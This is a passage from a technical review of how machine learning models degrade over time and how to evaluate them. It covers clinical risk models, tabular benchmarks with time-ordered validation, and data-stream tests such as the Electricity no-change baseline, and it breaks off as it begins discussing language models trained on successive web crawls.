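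Whether a model's accuracy dropped depended on how far back its training data went. A window that ends in 1991 or later has no patients from before 1988. For example, every patient in the window from 2000 to 2003 was diagnosed while the ten-digit code was in use. A model trained on this window could rely heavily on the code and did not have to learn to predict survival without it, but the code was blank for every new patient in 2004.

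A model trained on all history up to 2003 had also seen patients from 1975 to 1987, whose ten-digit fields were blank too, so it had learned to use other information, such as age and tumour type, when the code was missing. All-history models trained after 1988 avoided the drop, even when Zhou and colleagues cut the training data to the same amount as in the window.

Zhou and colleagues offer this as a likely explanation, based on the timing of the changes. If they are right, yearly updates would not have prevented the failure. A model retrained every year on the latest four years of data would have done well in 2003 and much worse in 2004, even though its newest training data were only a year old. A window ending in 2003 would have to be 17 years long to include any patients from before 1988.

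Older training data helps only if the new data resembles some of it. If the registries had dropped a field they had used since 1975, the past data would have included no patients without it. The same coding changes also affected the colon cancer records, where retraining on a recent window and on all past data worked about equally well.

### What the staleness curves hide

To compare training methods, Zhou and colleagues plot average AUROC against staleness. Each point on a curve averages a different set of models. For cancer, the point at one year averages 35 models, the point at 30 years averages six, and the point at 35 years is a single model from 1978. The points at high staleness include only early models, for which the recent window and all past data are nearly the same, or identical in the case of the 1978 model. Zhou and colleagues therefore grey out the part of each curve where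 the first window makes up at least half of all past data.

This changing mix probably explains much of the lung cancer result. The 13 windows ending between 1991 and 2003 contain only patients with the ten-digit code. At a staleness of one year, one of the 35 models in the average was trained on such a window and tested after the code disappeared. At ten years, ten of the 26 models were, and beyond 22 years none were, because the data end in 2013. Models trained on a recent window seem to catch up after 22 years, but this may only be because the affected models have left the average.

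Zhou and colleagues don't reduce their results to one number, because a summary could hide changes of this kind. Suppose the model trained up to 2003 lost 0.10 of AUROC in 2004 and the other 34 models lost nothing in their first year. The average one-year score would fall by only 0.003, and so would the mean of window minima with a one-year horizon. The lowest single score would reveal the failure, but the owner would need the full series to see when it happened and look for a cause.

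Blurred dates can hide sudden changes too. MIMIC-IV, the hospital database that Wild-Time also used, gives each patient's date as a three-year range, and Zhou and colleagues used the middle year. If a hospital changed a laboratory test in mid-2015, many patients from before and after the change would count as 2015 patients. This may partly explain why the curves for intensive care and X-rays are smooth. MIMIC-IV also leaves out records from a computer system that the hospital replaced in 2008. In an earlier version of the database, that replacement coincided with a sudden drop in AUROC.

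### Simple and complex models as they age

On random splits, a small neural network beat logistic regression on all three cancers, by 0.003 to 0.006 AUROC. When the methods were evaluated in time order, logistic regression overtook the network after 30 years for breast cancer, five for colon cancer and four for lung cancer. On the national COVID-19 data, the network and a method based on decision trees led for about seven months and then fell behind. On the intensive care data, logistic regression was the best method from the start.

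The exceptions were breast cancer and liver patients, where the tree-based method stayed ahead however old the models were. The breast cancer result for the network is also weak evidence, because at most six models are 30 or more years old, and none of those were trained on data from after 1983. The results also don't show much about large networks, since the networks tested had only three or five hidden units.

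The leads on random splits were small enough to change between versions of the study. On the Pennsylvania data, the tree-based method led logistic regression by 0.012 in *Model Evaluation in Medical Datasets Over Time* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2022) and by 0.002 in the version from a year later.

The cancer tests also let the developer use outcomes that would not yet have been known. EMDOT dates patients by diagnosis, but five-year survival can't be confirmed until five years later. At the end of 2003, a real developer would have had complete outcomes only for patients diagnosed up to 1998, so the newest training data would already have been six years old when the model was first used on new patients in 2004. Based on Zhou and colleagues' averages, logistic regression would then have outperformed the network for colon and lung cancer from the start.

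### Ranking patients and predicting beds

AUROC can stay high while the predicted risks become wrong. The children's hospital study in Perth, *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, measured both. It added up each day's predicted admission probabilities to estimate how many beds the hospital would need, and compared the total with the actual number of admissions, which averaged about 38 a day over five years.

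| Retraining interval | AUROC | Daily error in beds |
|---|---|---|
| Week | 0.843 | 2.57 |
| Month | 0.844 | 2.73 |
| Three months | 0.842 | 3.69 |
| Six months | 0.840 | 3.53 |
| Year | 0.837 | 4.08 |
| Two years | 0.831 | 3.94 |
| Three years | 0.843 | 5.86 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 |

Retraining every three years gave as good an AUROC as retraining every week, but more than twice the bed error. Monthly retraining was about as good as weekly on both measures and took a quarter of the computing. The small reversals in the table, such as a lower bed error when retraining every two years than every year, may depend on when the few updates happened.

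At another hospital in Western Australia, Williams and colleagues used all past data for each update. Over six years, the model without updates had an AUROC of 0.875 and a daily error of 7.42 beds. Quarterly retraining gave 0.892 and 4.48 beds, and half-yearly retraining gave 0.893 and 4.02 beds. (The abstract swaps the two bed errors for the retrained models.) The retrained models' AUROC gradually rose over time, but so did their bed error. Williams and colleagues suggest that recent changes may have had too little weight relative to all the older data.

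The children's hospital study used a rolling window, and with weekly retraining its bed error fell from 2.47 in 2019 to 1.78 in 2024. This fits the idea that a window keeps predicted risks closer to current admission rates. But the two studies differed in hospitals, models and retraining intervals, and neither compared a rolling window with all past data on the same patients.

A model can also become less useful without getting worse at ranking. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) studied 27.8 million yearly observations of 7.2 million veterans, scored by a model that the US Veterans Health Administration trained on records from 2016. The model flags the 10% of veterans at highest risk of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. Among those flagged, the share who were hospitalized or died in that time fell from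 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores, while AUROC stayed stable. The largest fall, from about 18.4% to 15.7%, came between the 2018 and 2019 scores. The outcomes for the 2019 scores ran only to March 2020, when the pandemic was just beginning in the US.

The outcome fell from 3.76% to 2.97% of veterans, which can explain almost all of the decline from 18.3% to 14.3%. The score flagged about 48% of these cases in both years. Because it always flagged 10% of veterans, fewer cases meant more false alarms. A retrained model would have had to flag about 62% of the cases to get back to 18.3%, so retraining might not have solved the problem.

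### How much new data an update needs

Using a very short window can do more harm than keeping an old model. Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, built a score from 14 survey answers to estimate which American students had attempted suicide in the past year. They trained it on the 2015 survey and tested it on the surveys of 2017, 2019, 2021 and 2023. AUROC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, but the score overestimated the average risk in three of the four surveys.

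Ma and colleagues then compared ways to update the score with 250 to 4,000 newly labelled students. Refitting the whole model on 250 students lowered the median AUROC by 0.036 to 0.043. About one student in ten reported an attempt, so a group of 250 would include only about 25 who did. A simpler update, intercept recalibration, moves all predicted risks up or down together and leaves the ranking unchanged. With 250 labels, it beat refitting in all 50 repetitions. With 2,000 labels, it brought the predicted risks close to the observed ones in 92% to 100% of repetitions.

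Ma and colleagues did not test a model trained on the old and new students together, which would be the equivalent of retraining on all past data. Their results show that refitting on a few new cases alone is risky, but not that the original model with a corrected intercept is the best choice.

Recent data did better in a Canadian study of deaths in hospital. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The researchers trained a neural network on data from 2010 to 2018 and simulated updates from March 2019 to August 2020. Updating when they detected a change in the data worked better than updating at fixed intervals or not at all. Updating on the previous 60 days of data worked best, while longer training periods led to forgetting and overfitting. Because the study used continual learning,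 the network could still draw on the earlier years, unlike an EMDOT window model.

The size of the gain is doubtful. Subasri and colleagues report that updating raised AUROC by 0.44 over the unchanged model during the pandemic. Even if the unchanged model had been guessing at random, with an AUROC of 0.5, the updated one would have had to reach 0.94, but the original network scored no more than 0.87 on any group of diagnoses they report. They also seem to have chosen the 60 days and other settings using the same months they tested on, which would be look-ahead leakage.

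### When updates made little or uneven difference

Newer training data do not always produce a more accurate model. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026) trained one model on each year of Hong Kong admissions from 2008 to 2017 and tested all ten on patients from 2018. These results fill one column of the accuracy table. AUROC was 0.852 for the oldest model and 0.878 for the newest, but the highest score, 0.881, came from the 2013 data. The difference is too small to justify choosing the 2013 model over the newest one, but the result suggests that five-year-old data had lost little of their value.

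In *Machine learning and clinician predictions of antibiotic resistance in Enterobacterales bloodstream infections* (2025), resistance to seven antibiotics had been fairly stable. Models trained on patients from 2017 to 2021 did about as well in 2023 as models retrained or updated with data from 2022.

An update can also affect groups of patients differently. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained models on operations at US veterans' hospitals in 2013 and tested them every quarter from 2014 to 2023, using 1.74 million operations. They corrected the predicted risks whenever monitoring detected a mismatch with the outcomes, making two updates for deaths, six for unplanned readmissions and four for pneumonia. The updates affected overall performance more than the gaps between Black and White patients or between women and men. Some of these gaps narrowed after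 an update and others widened, so a hospital would have to measure performance separately for each group to know whether an update had helped all its patients.

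## Business data tables: choosing a model when the test data lie in the future

A developer has to choose a model's settings, such as how many decision trees to build or how fast a neural network learns, before the test period begins. Developers usually set aside some past data as a validation set, train each candidate on the rest, and keep the one that scores best on the validation set. They also need a validation set to decide when to stop training a neural network, because a network that trains for too long starts to memorize its examples.

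Both the train-once and the updated protocol need a rule for picking the validation data. The rule affects which candidate model the developer selects. It also affects what the model learns from, because data set aside for validation are not available for training. When the data change over time, it matters which dates the developer sets aside for validation.

### Random and time-ordered tests in TabReD

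In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) reviewed 100 datasets from earlier benchmarks for data tables. They judged that 53 might change over time, but only 15 had the dates needed to split them by time. They therefore assembled eight industrial datasets with dates. Four came from public competitions and cover insurance sales, shopping offers, loan defaults and Moscow home prices. The other four came from a large technology company and cover cooking times, grocery deliveries, driving times and temperatures.

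To see how much the split matters, they made three time-ordered splits of each dataset and three random ones with training, validation and test sets of the same sizes. They trained four methods on every split with 15 random seeds:

- XGBoost builds boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones.
- MLP is a plain neural network.
- MLP-PLR is the same network with a richer encoding of numerical inputs.
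- TabR is a network that looks up similar training rows before it predicts.

XGBoost's lead over the plain networks was smaller in the time-ordered tests than in the random ones on all eight datasets except loan defaults and driving times. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that boosted trees may benefit from look-ahead leakage in random splits. TabR also looked better in the random tests, where it beat the plain network on cooking times and insurance and beat XGBoost on temperatures.

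XGBoost remained a good choice despite its smaller lead. In the main time-ordered comparison, which covered more methods, its average rank over the eight datasets was 2.9, against 3.8 for MLP-PLR, 5.0 for MLP and 6.0 for TabR. Only a group of MLP-PLR networks with averaged predictions did better, at 2.4. A developer who had picked XGBoost using a random test split would have chosen well but overestimated its advantage.

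This comparison is more convincing than one between separate benchmarks because it keeps the data and the set sizes the same. *Beyond IID* (2026) tested 11 models on 142 tables. Several of the models were foundation models, which are pretrained networks that predict from example rows without further training. These trailed tuned conventional methods on the dated tables. But 57% of the dated tables had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others, and time order had no significant effect once the analysis controlled for size.

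Repeating a random split doesn't reveal the problem. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) used ten random splits of fuel data from a Canadian ship, and each model's test error barely changed between splits. When the data were split by date, the tree-based models' training and test scores were far apart. Random tests don't always give higher scores than time-ordered ones, though. In *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026), a study of advertisement clicks, the random test's AUROC ranged from 0.0042 lower to 0.0157 higher than the time-ordered test's, depending on the test day.

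TabReD's comparison doesn't establish why XGBoost did worse relative to other models under the time-ordered split, because a random split changes the training and validation data as well as the test data. The reason may be that the test data came from the future, or that the time-ordered split left the most recent data before the test period out of training.

### Three validation rules, one test set

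Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, separated the two by keeping TabReD's time-ordered test data fixed and changing only how they divided the earlier data. Suppose a developer has data from January to December and the test starts the following January. The three rules would then work roughly like this:

- **Latest data for validation** (TabReD's rule): train on January to October and validate on November and December.
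- **Random validation**: draw validation rows from all twelve months and train on the rest.
- **Oldest data for validation** (Cai and Ye's proposal): validate on January and February and train on March to December.

Compared with TabReD's rule, random validation improved results on the later test data by 2.17%, and Cai and Ye's proposal improved them by 2.18%. These figures are averages over eleven methods and eight datasets. They combine percentage increases in AUROC for the three yes-or-no tasks with percentage decreases in RMSE (root mean squared error) for the five numerical ones. The averages for individual datasets vary widely.

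| Dataset | Random validation | Oldest data for validation |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping offers | +7.7% | +7.7% |
| Home prices | +6.2% | +6.4% |
| Loan defaults | +1.9% | +2.8% |
| Temperatures | +0.9% | +0.2% |
| Driving times | +0.3% | +0.3% |
| Insurance sales | +0.2% | +0.1% |
| Grocery deliveries | +0.2% | 0.0% |
| Cooking times | +0.1% | 0.0% |

The shopping offers and home prices datasets account for about 80% of the gain under either rule. According to Cai and Ye, their rows are also the most unevenly spread over time. The choice of rule hardly mattered on most of the other datasets.

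The average gain on loan defaults is misleading because it comes from four neural networks whose AUROC was below 0.6 under every rule. The plain network, for example, went from 0.473 to 0.553 with random validation, a large percentage gain, but both models are nearly useless. The other seven methods had AUROCs above 0.8, and all seven got worse with random validation, by 2.2% on average.

The validation rule also changed which method ranked first. The table gives average ranks among the eleven methods, where lower is better. CatBoost and LightGBM are boosted trees like XGBoost, TabM combines several neural networks, and ModernNCA looks up similar rows, as TabR does.

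| Validation data | CatBoost | XGBoost | LightGBM | TabM | ModernNCA | MLP-PLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 4.25 | 3.38 | 4.75 | 3.13 | 6.50 | 4.38 |
| Random | 3.13 | 3.13 | 4.88 | 2.75 | 4.75 | 5.63 |
| Oldest | 2.13 | 3.38 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 4.88 | 5.75 |

On home prices, MLP-PLR had a lower error than XGBoost under TabReD's validation rule (0.2412 against 0.2475). With the oldest data used for validation instead, XGBoost had the lower error on the same test homes (0.2262 against 0.2361). The validation rule, rather than the future test data, may therefore explain part of why tree-based models have a smaller lead in TabReD's time-ordered tests.

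The performance of a later method depends less on the validation rule. In *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data*, Cai and Ye (2025) adjusted the centre, scale and skew of each input according to its date, so that a model can learn, for instance, that the threshold for a high salary rises over the years. TabM with this adjustment had the best average rank under all three rules, whereas CatBoost ranked second of 20 methods with the oldest data for validation but sixth of 17 with the latest. However, the improvement over ordinary TabM was small and just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

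### Lag and validation bias

Cai and Ye give two main reasons why TabReD's rule did worse, and tested both with MLP-PLR, ModernNCA and TabM.

The first is lag. TabReD's rule uses the newest past data to choose the model but never to train it, so the model is already somewhat out of date when the test begins. With the same validation and test data, moving the training data closer to the test period improved results by 1.62% on average. ModernNCA gained most, 2.19%, presumably because it looks up past rows directly and could retrieve newer ones. *TabDivER* (2026) describes a related weakness in foundation models that retrieve similar rows. Two rows can look alike but have different labels because the relation between inputs and labels has changed.

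Nearly all the benefit of reducing lag again came from two of the eight datasets. Home prices accounted for about three quarters of the 1.62% improvement and shopping offers for almost all the rest. This is good evidence that lag can matter a lot, but not that it usually does.

The second reason is bias in the validation set. Validation data that directly follow the training data are closer to them in time than the test data are, so they may favour a candidate that does well in the near future but badly later. Cai and Ye kept the training and test data fixed and picked validation data with a time gap from the training data closer to that of the test data. This improved results by 0.59%.

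Their proposal tries to fix both problems by validating on data older than the training data. It assumes that data a few months older than the training data differ from them about as much as data a few months newer. In their test, moving the validation data from after the training data to before them lowered performance by 0.91%, which is less than the 1.62% gained by reducing lag. The assumption is reasonable for gradual change. But a sudden new policy or product would have no counterpart in the oldest data, so validating on them could not show which candidate model would still predict well afterwards.

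### Random validation with a time-ordered test

Random validation sometimes picks better models even though a random test is misleading, because the two sets have different purposes. The test score has to be close to the model's future accuracy, while the validation scores only have to rank the better candidate first, which they can do even if both are far too high.

Suppose two candidate models score 95% and 93% in random validation, and 85% and 82% on next year's data. Random validation ranks the models correctly but overestimates both accuracies by at least ten percentage points, so reporting 95% as the expected accuracy would be wrong. Random validation causes no look-ahead leakage into the test as long as every validation row comes from before the cut-off, as in Cai and Ye's experiment.

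Random validation can also pick the wrong candidate, because it favours models that exploit data points close together in time. Its advantage in Cai and Ye's experiment probably came mostly from the newer training data. A developer can get this benefit without random validation by choosing the settings on the latest data and then retraining on all the data. *Selecting Hyperparameters for Tree-Boosting* (2026) also retrained on all the data, though it used random splits to choose the settings. Cai and Ye's comparison did not include this retraining, so it does not show that the latest data are a poor choice for validation when the developer retrains.

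The results in *Beyond IID* support this explanation. For dated tables, the benchmark cuts the past into time intervals and holds out each in turn for validation. A conventional method averages the predictions of all the resulting models, usually eight, so most of them train on the newest data under either rule. In a check with three methods, splitting the validation data by time or group gave better results on average than splitting it randomly. A linear model and LightGBM clearly improved, while a third method, based on random trees, was almost unaffected.

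That check used only one test split per dataset. It also pooled dated tables with grouped ones, where a model has to make predictions for groups missing from its training data, such as a new hospital. The size of the benefit for dated tables alone is therefore unclear.

A longer validation window provides more data, but some of it is older. The same trade-off applies to the training windows for medical records. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2024) proposes a method that adapts the length of the validation window to the data.

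A random test is sometimes the right choice. *Beyond IID* gives the example of an investigator looking for fraud among past transactions. The unlabelled transactions come from the same period as the labelled ones, so a random test matches the task, and a time-ordered test would make the model look worse than it is. A bank that wants to stop fraud in new transactions needs the time-ordered test.

### Scores within the test period

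Neither Rubachev and colleagues nor Cai and Ye report a worst-period score. For each dataset, they calculate one AUROC or RMSE over the whole test period, then average ranks or percentage changes across datasets.

Rubachev and colleagues plotted errors over time for some datasets, and the patterns differed. Errors rose during the test period for insurance sales and home prices. For cooking times, errors were much higher at certain times of day. For loan defaults, errors fell even as the data moved further from the training data, possibly because the later cases were easier to predict. So the worst period isn't always the last, and monthly averages would hide a failure that happens every evening.

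Cai and Ye report that their rule is more stable than random validation, meaning that scores vary less across repeated training runs. A model can be stable in this sense and still fail in the same month in every run. Compared with TabReD's rule, the standard deviation of the scores rose by 154% on average with random validation and by 17% with Cai and Ye's rule. Some of this difference arises because the random figure covers three different splits and the others only one. The extra variation still matters to a developer who draws a single random split. On loan defaults, for example, random validation raised LightGBM's standard deviation from 0.0004 to 0.0081.

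## Electricity prices and photo streams: testing on each example before training on it

The models in the earlier cases went weeks, months or years between updates. On a data stream, such as sensor readings or uploaded photographs, a model can learn from every example as soon as its label arrives. Researchers usually test such models by prequential evaluation, also known as test-then-train. The model predicts each example's label, the tester scores the prediction against the true label, and the model then trains on that example before the next one arrives. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) traces the method to work by Dawid in 1984.

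Testing on each example before training on it is the updated protocol with a period of one example, the shortest possible, and a horizon K of 1. The tester doesn't have to set any data aside, and the model is still never tested on an example it has already trained on. But each test example comes directly after the training data. If neighbouring examples tend to have the same label, a model can score well by repeating the last label it saw.

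### Running accuracy and recent accuracy

Let aₜ be 1 if the prediction for example t is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The running accuracy after t examples is

Aₜ = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₜ) / t = [(t − 1)Aₜ₋₁ + aₜ] / t

This is the updated protocol's average accuracy. Worst-period accuracy is useless with periods this short, because a single error gives a period with an accuracy of 0. To find bad stretches, testers compute accuracy over a window, such as the latest 1,000 examples, or let old results fade. Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation methods and decision theory for classification of streaming data*, use the formula

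Fₜ = α aₜ + (1 − α)Fₜ₋₁

With α = 0.001, a result from 1,000 examples ago counts 37% as much as the latest one.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time for 9,000 examples and 50% of the time for the next 1,000. Its running accuracy is still 86%. The fading version has dropped to about 65%, and accuracy over the last 1,000 examples is 50%.

### Repeating the last electricity label

The Electricity dataset has 45,312 half-hourly records from the market in New South Wales, Australia, from May 1996 to December 1998. The task is to predict whether the price is above or below its average over the previous 24 hours. By the end of 2013, researchers had used the dataset in more than 70 experiments on data streams, often to show that a classifier adapts well to change.

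In *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, Žliobaitė (2013) tested a rule that always predicts the previous label. This no-change rule ignores demand, time of day and every other input, yet it was 85.3% accurate. About 58% of the labels are "down", so if they came in random order, the rule would be right only 0.58² + 0.42² = 51% of the time.

The labels come in long runs. "Down" follows "down" 87% of the time and "up" follows "up" 83% of the time, so a label matches the previous one with probability 0.58 × 0.87 + 0.42 × 0.83 = 0.853. The label changes in the other 14.7% of records, so an average run lasts about 6.8 half-hours. This makes sense because a price above its daily average often stays there for hours.

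Most published classifiers did worse than this rule. *Pitfalls in Benchmarking Data Stream Classification and How to Avoid Them* (Bifet, Read and colleagues, 2013) collected 16 published results on the dataset, and only six were above the rule's 85.3%. One of those six came from a test on part of the data. Žliobaitė also ran 11 classifiers in standard software, and only two beat the rule, the better one with 88.6%.

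The runs can also make a useless method of adapting look good. Many stream classifiers restart on recent data when an alarm detects change. Žliobaitė considered a classifier that predicts the most common label since its last restart and whose alarm goes off at random. Its accuracy rises as false alarms become more frequent. With no alarms, it always predicts "down" and scores 58%. With an alarm after every example, it becomes the no-change rule and scores 85%.

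Žliobaitė and colleagues found the same effect in a classifier that used the inputs. They then rearranged the records within each class, which kept the order of the labels but stopped the inputs for each class from changing over time. Random alarms still raised accuracy. When they shuffled all the records, which broke up the runs, random alarms lowered it. Higher prequential accuracy after more frequent updates therefore does not by itself show that a model has adapted to a change in the data.

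Other datasets besides Electricity have this problem. The table gives the percentage accuracy of always predicting the most common class and of the no-change rule.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Most common class | No-change rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Price up or down | 58 | 85 |
| Forest Covertype | Type of forest on a plot of land | 49 | 95 |
| KDD99 | Normal network traffic or a type of attack | 56 | 99 |
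| Airlines | Whether a flight is delayed | 55 | 58 |
| Ozone | Whether a day has high ozone | 97 | 95 |

Žliobaitė and colleagues tested five classifiers on all of these except Airlines. None of the classifiers beat the no-change rule on the first three. Forest Covertype's rows have no dates and are ordered by geography, so it doesn't record change over time.

### A score relative to the no-change rule

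Bifet and colleagues proposed a statistic that measures how far a model improves on the no-change rule. If p is the model's accuracy and q is the rule's accuracy on the same examples, then

corrected score = (p − q) / (1 − q)

A perfect model scores 1, a model as accurate as the rule scores 0, and a less accurate one scores below 0. Bifet and colleagues called this statistic Kappa Plus, but later papers call it Kappa-Temporal or temporal kappa.

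Here is an invented sequence of ten labels, U for up and D for down. The label just before the first one was U.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | U | U | U | D | D | D | D | D | U | U |
| No-change rule | U | U | U | U | D | D | D | D | D | U |
| Model | U | D | U | D | D | U | D | D | U | D |

The model is right seven times and the no-change rule eight times, so the corrected score is (0.7 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = −0.5. Cohen's kappa, an older statistic, compares the model with random guesses that use each label as often as the model does. Such guesses would be right half the time, so the model's kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, which looks respectable even though the no-change rule's kappa is higher, at 0.6.

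The model correctly predicts both turning points (examples 4 and 9), while the no-change rule misses every turning point by definition. An owner who needs to know when the price will cross its average would be better off with the model, despite its negative score.

A positive corrected score can also be misleading when one class is very common. On Ozone, a model with 96% accuracy would beat the no-change rule but not a rule that never predicts high ozone. Žliobaitė and colleagues therefore take the square root of the product of the corrected score and Cohen's kappa, counting negative values as 0.

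A model can beat the no-change rule on average and still do worse than it in some periods. Bifet and colleagues computed the corrected score over windows of 1,000 electricity records, about three weeks each. Leveraging Bagging, which combines ten decision trees, scored above zero for long periods but below zero in others.

### Classifying photographs without looking at them

Photo streams have similar runs. CLOC is a set of 39 million Flickr photographs in time order, and the model has to predict which of about 700 regions each one comes from. CGLM has about 460,000 photographs from Wikimedia Commons, showing 10,788 landmarks.

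*Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) tested a "blind" classifier that never sees the photographs and predicts the most common label among the last k. On CGLM, its best accuracy was 50%, with k = 1 (the no-change rule), compared with 0.01% for random guessing. On CLOC, its best accuracy was 17%, with k = 10, compared with 2% for random guessing. The blind classifier probably beats random guessing because people upload several photographs of the same place in a row.

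CLOC's creators had guarded against this by testing each model on photographs from a different user in the next batch, according to *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint* (2023). That paper and several others dropped the safeguard and tested on whatever photograph came next.

Hammoud and colleagues built a neural network called OverAdapt to see whether one could exploit the runs too. It takes features from a fixed pretrained network and trains only its last layer, always on the newest photographs. Its next-example accuracy on CGLM was 82%, more than 30 points above the best earlier method they tested. But at the end of the stream, it scored only 5% on held-out photographs from the whole period. On CLOC, the two figures were 27% and 1%.

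Training on the newest photographs was the main cause. A network trained on random samples of all past photographs scored only 34% on the next CGLM examples but 42% on the held-out ones.

### Near-future accuracy

Hammoud and colleagues proposed near-future accuracy, which leaves a gap of S examples between training and testing. Here aₜ is 1 if the model trained on examples up to t is right about example t + 1 + S. The tester averages these results as before, and S = 0 gives the ordinary running accuracy. In effect, the model works as if every label arrived S examples late.

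They chose the smallest gap at which the blind classifier did no better than random guessing. That gap was 256 photographs on CGLM and 16,384 on CLOC, less than 0.1% of each stream. A short gap limits how much the data can change between training and testing.

The gap reversed the ranking. On CGLM, networks that trained on the newest photographs lost about 70 points, while those that trained on random samples of the past scored about the same as before and came out well ahead. Hammoud and colleagues report a loss of 20 to 40 points on CLOC, but the networks had started at 24% and 27%, so they can't have lost more than 27 points.

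They conclude that remembering old data and adapting to new data go together, which is plausible for landmarks because they look much the same from year to year. But the link is weaker than this suggests. Networks that trained on half new and half old photographs had nearly the same near-future accuracy on CGLM as networks that sampled the whole past evenly, even though they remembered less.

Whether label order is a shortcut or useful information depends on the task. An electricity trader knows the latest price and should use it, so Žliobaitė and colleagues added the last label to their classifiers' inputs. Accuracy on Electricity rose a lot, but only to about the level of the no-change rule or slightly above. A photo service that has to locate a picture from its content can't assume it knows where the previous one was taken, so it needs a test with a gap.

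### What a gap does not repair

A gap stops a model from benefiting by copying the latest labels, but the model can still exploit longer cycles. In the electricity data, labels are most likely to match when they are a whole number of days apart, with 48 records per day. With a gap of about a day, a model could still score well by repeating the label from the same time the day before. A tester should try several simple rules at several gaps.

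A gap between training and test examples also means the model has learned from older data, so accuracy may drop because the data really changed. In *Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams*, Verma, Nowak-Assis and colleagues (2026) used smart-meter data where the task is to identify which of ten households produced a day's readings. When they delayed each label by 1,000 examples, the accuracy of TabFM, a foundation model for data tables, fell from 92.6% to 61.3%. Copying the last label can't explain the 92.6%, because the no-change rule, which does exactly that, scored only 1.1%. If all ten households reported every day, 1,000 examples cover about 100 days, long enough for the season to change.

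The test examples still come in runs of related examples. A thousand photographs from 100 uploads give a less precise estimate of a model's accuracy than a thousand unrelated ones, so a margin of error that treats them as independent is too small, with or without a gap.

A gap also does not prevent look-ahead leakage through tuning. Poovendran, Stocco and Bushnell (2026), in *AIBL*, avoided this leakage on Electricity by using the first 5,000 records to start their models, the next 5,000 to choose settings and the remaining 35,312 for the test.

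Prequential tests also usually pause the stream while the model trains. Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues (2023), in *Real Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning*, let the CLOC stream continue during training and found that a simple baseline beat the leading methods.

### Stream benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Prequential evaluation is still standard. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) lists it as one of two common procedures, along with testing on a separate held-out set. The no-change rule is used less consistently, although MOA, a software package for data streams, includes both the rule and the corrected score, according to MOA's *temporal dependency in classification*.

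Verma and colleagues follow most of the advice from 2013 and 2014. They report results for the no-change rule and the most common class, along with the corrected score, and they use only real datasets whose rows are in the order they arrived. Here are some of their accuracies on Electricity, with corrected scores calculated from them.

| Method | Accuracy | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| SAM-kNN (compares with stored examples) | 82.5% | −0.19 |
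| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree | 83.9% | −0.10 |
| No-change rule | 85.3% | 0 |
| Adaptive Random Forest | 90.0% | 0.32 |
| TabFM with the latest 1,000 examples | 95.0% | 0.66 |

TabFM is clearly doing more than copying the last label. But this version of the dataset includes the price as an input, and the label depends on how the price compares with its recent average. If that input is the price for the same half-hour, a model can infer much of the label from it. The version that Žliobaitė and colleagues used in 2014 had five inputs, none of which was the price. Leveraging Bagging was less accurate than the no-change rule in their test but scored 89.0% in Verma and colleagues' test, so accuracies from the two versions are not comparable.

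Other recent papers are harder to interpret. Poovendran and colleagues report 87.7% for their own method on Electricity and 79.7% to 86.0% for three others, but give no figure for the no-change rule. If the rule also scores about 85.3% on their part of the data, it beats two of the four methods. *Sequential Regression Learning with Randomized Algorithms* (2025) suggests that its model's steady error rate of about 0.146 may come from the model's ability to adapt, but the no-change rule has almost the same error rate, 0.147.

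The corrected score can also miss a model that exploits the order of the labels. On Verma and colleagues' photographs of ten buildings in Venice, the no-change rule scored 0%, so the corrected score equals plain accuracy. Random guessing would score higher, about 10%, so these labels are not in random order either. The same building almost never appears twice in a row, and a model could exploit that without any penalty.

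The survey *Recent Advances of Foundation Language Models-based Continual Learning* (2024) includes near-future accuracy among its measures for online learning. Verma and colleagues' tests with labels arriving 100 or 1,000 examples late create the same kind of gap between training and test examples, though they don't report the measure under that name.

Some researchers add a worst-case score. *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (2026) reports accuracy on each incoming batch and the lowest accuracy from tests run every 50 batches on all classes seen so far. DER++, one of the methods tested, was 0.7 points less accurate on incoming batches than another system, but its lowest accuracy was 6.5 points higher. The worst-case score partly measures forgetting, because the tests include old classes.

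## Language models trained on successive web crawls

Large language models take so much computing to train that developers usually wait months between versions, whereas a stream classifier can learn from every new example. Most of the training text comes from web crawls, which are copies of many web pages. Common Crawl, the best-known collection, has been online since 2007 and publishes a new crawl about once a month. Developers typically mix many crawls and train each new model on them from scratch.

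In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested whether a developer could instead keep updating one model with each new crawl. They worked at a far larger scale than Madaan and colleagues, who used monthly news.

### Twelve checkpoints from 114 crawls

Li and colleagues used 114 monthly crawls from May 2013 to July 2024. Their main models had 3 billion weights, and each began with 110 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the first crawl. Each later crawl added about 2.9 billion tokens in the larger of two training runs, bringing the total to 440 billion, and about 1 billion in the smaller run, bringing the total to 220 billion.

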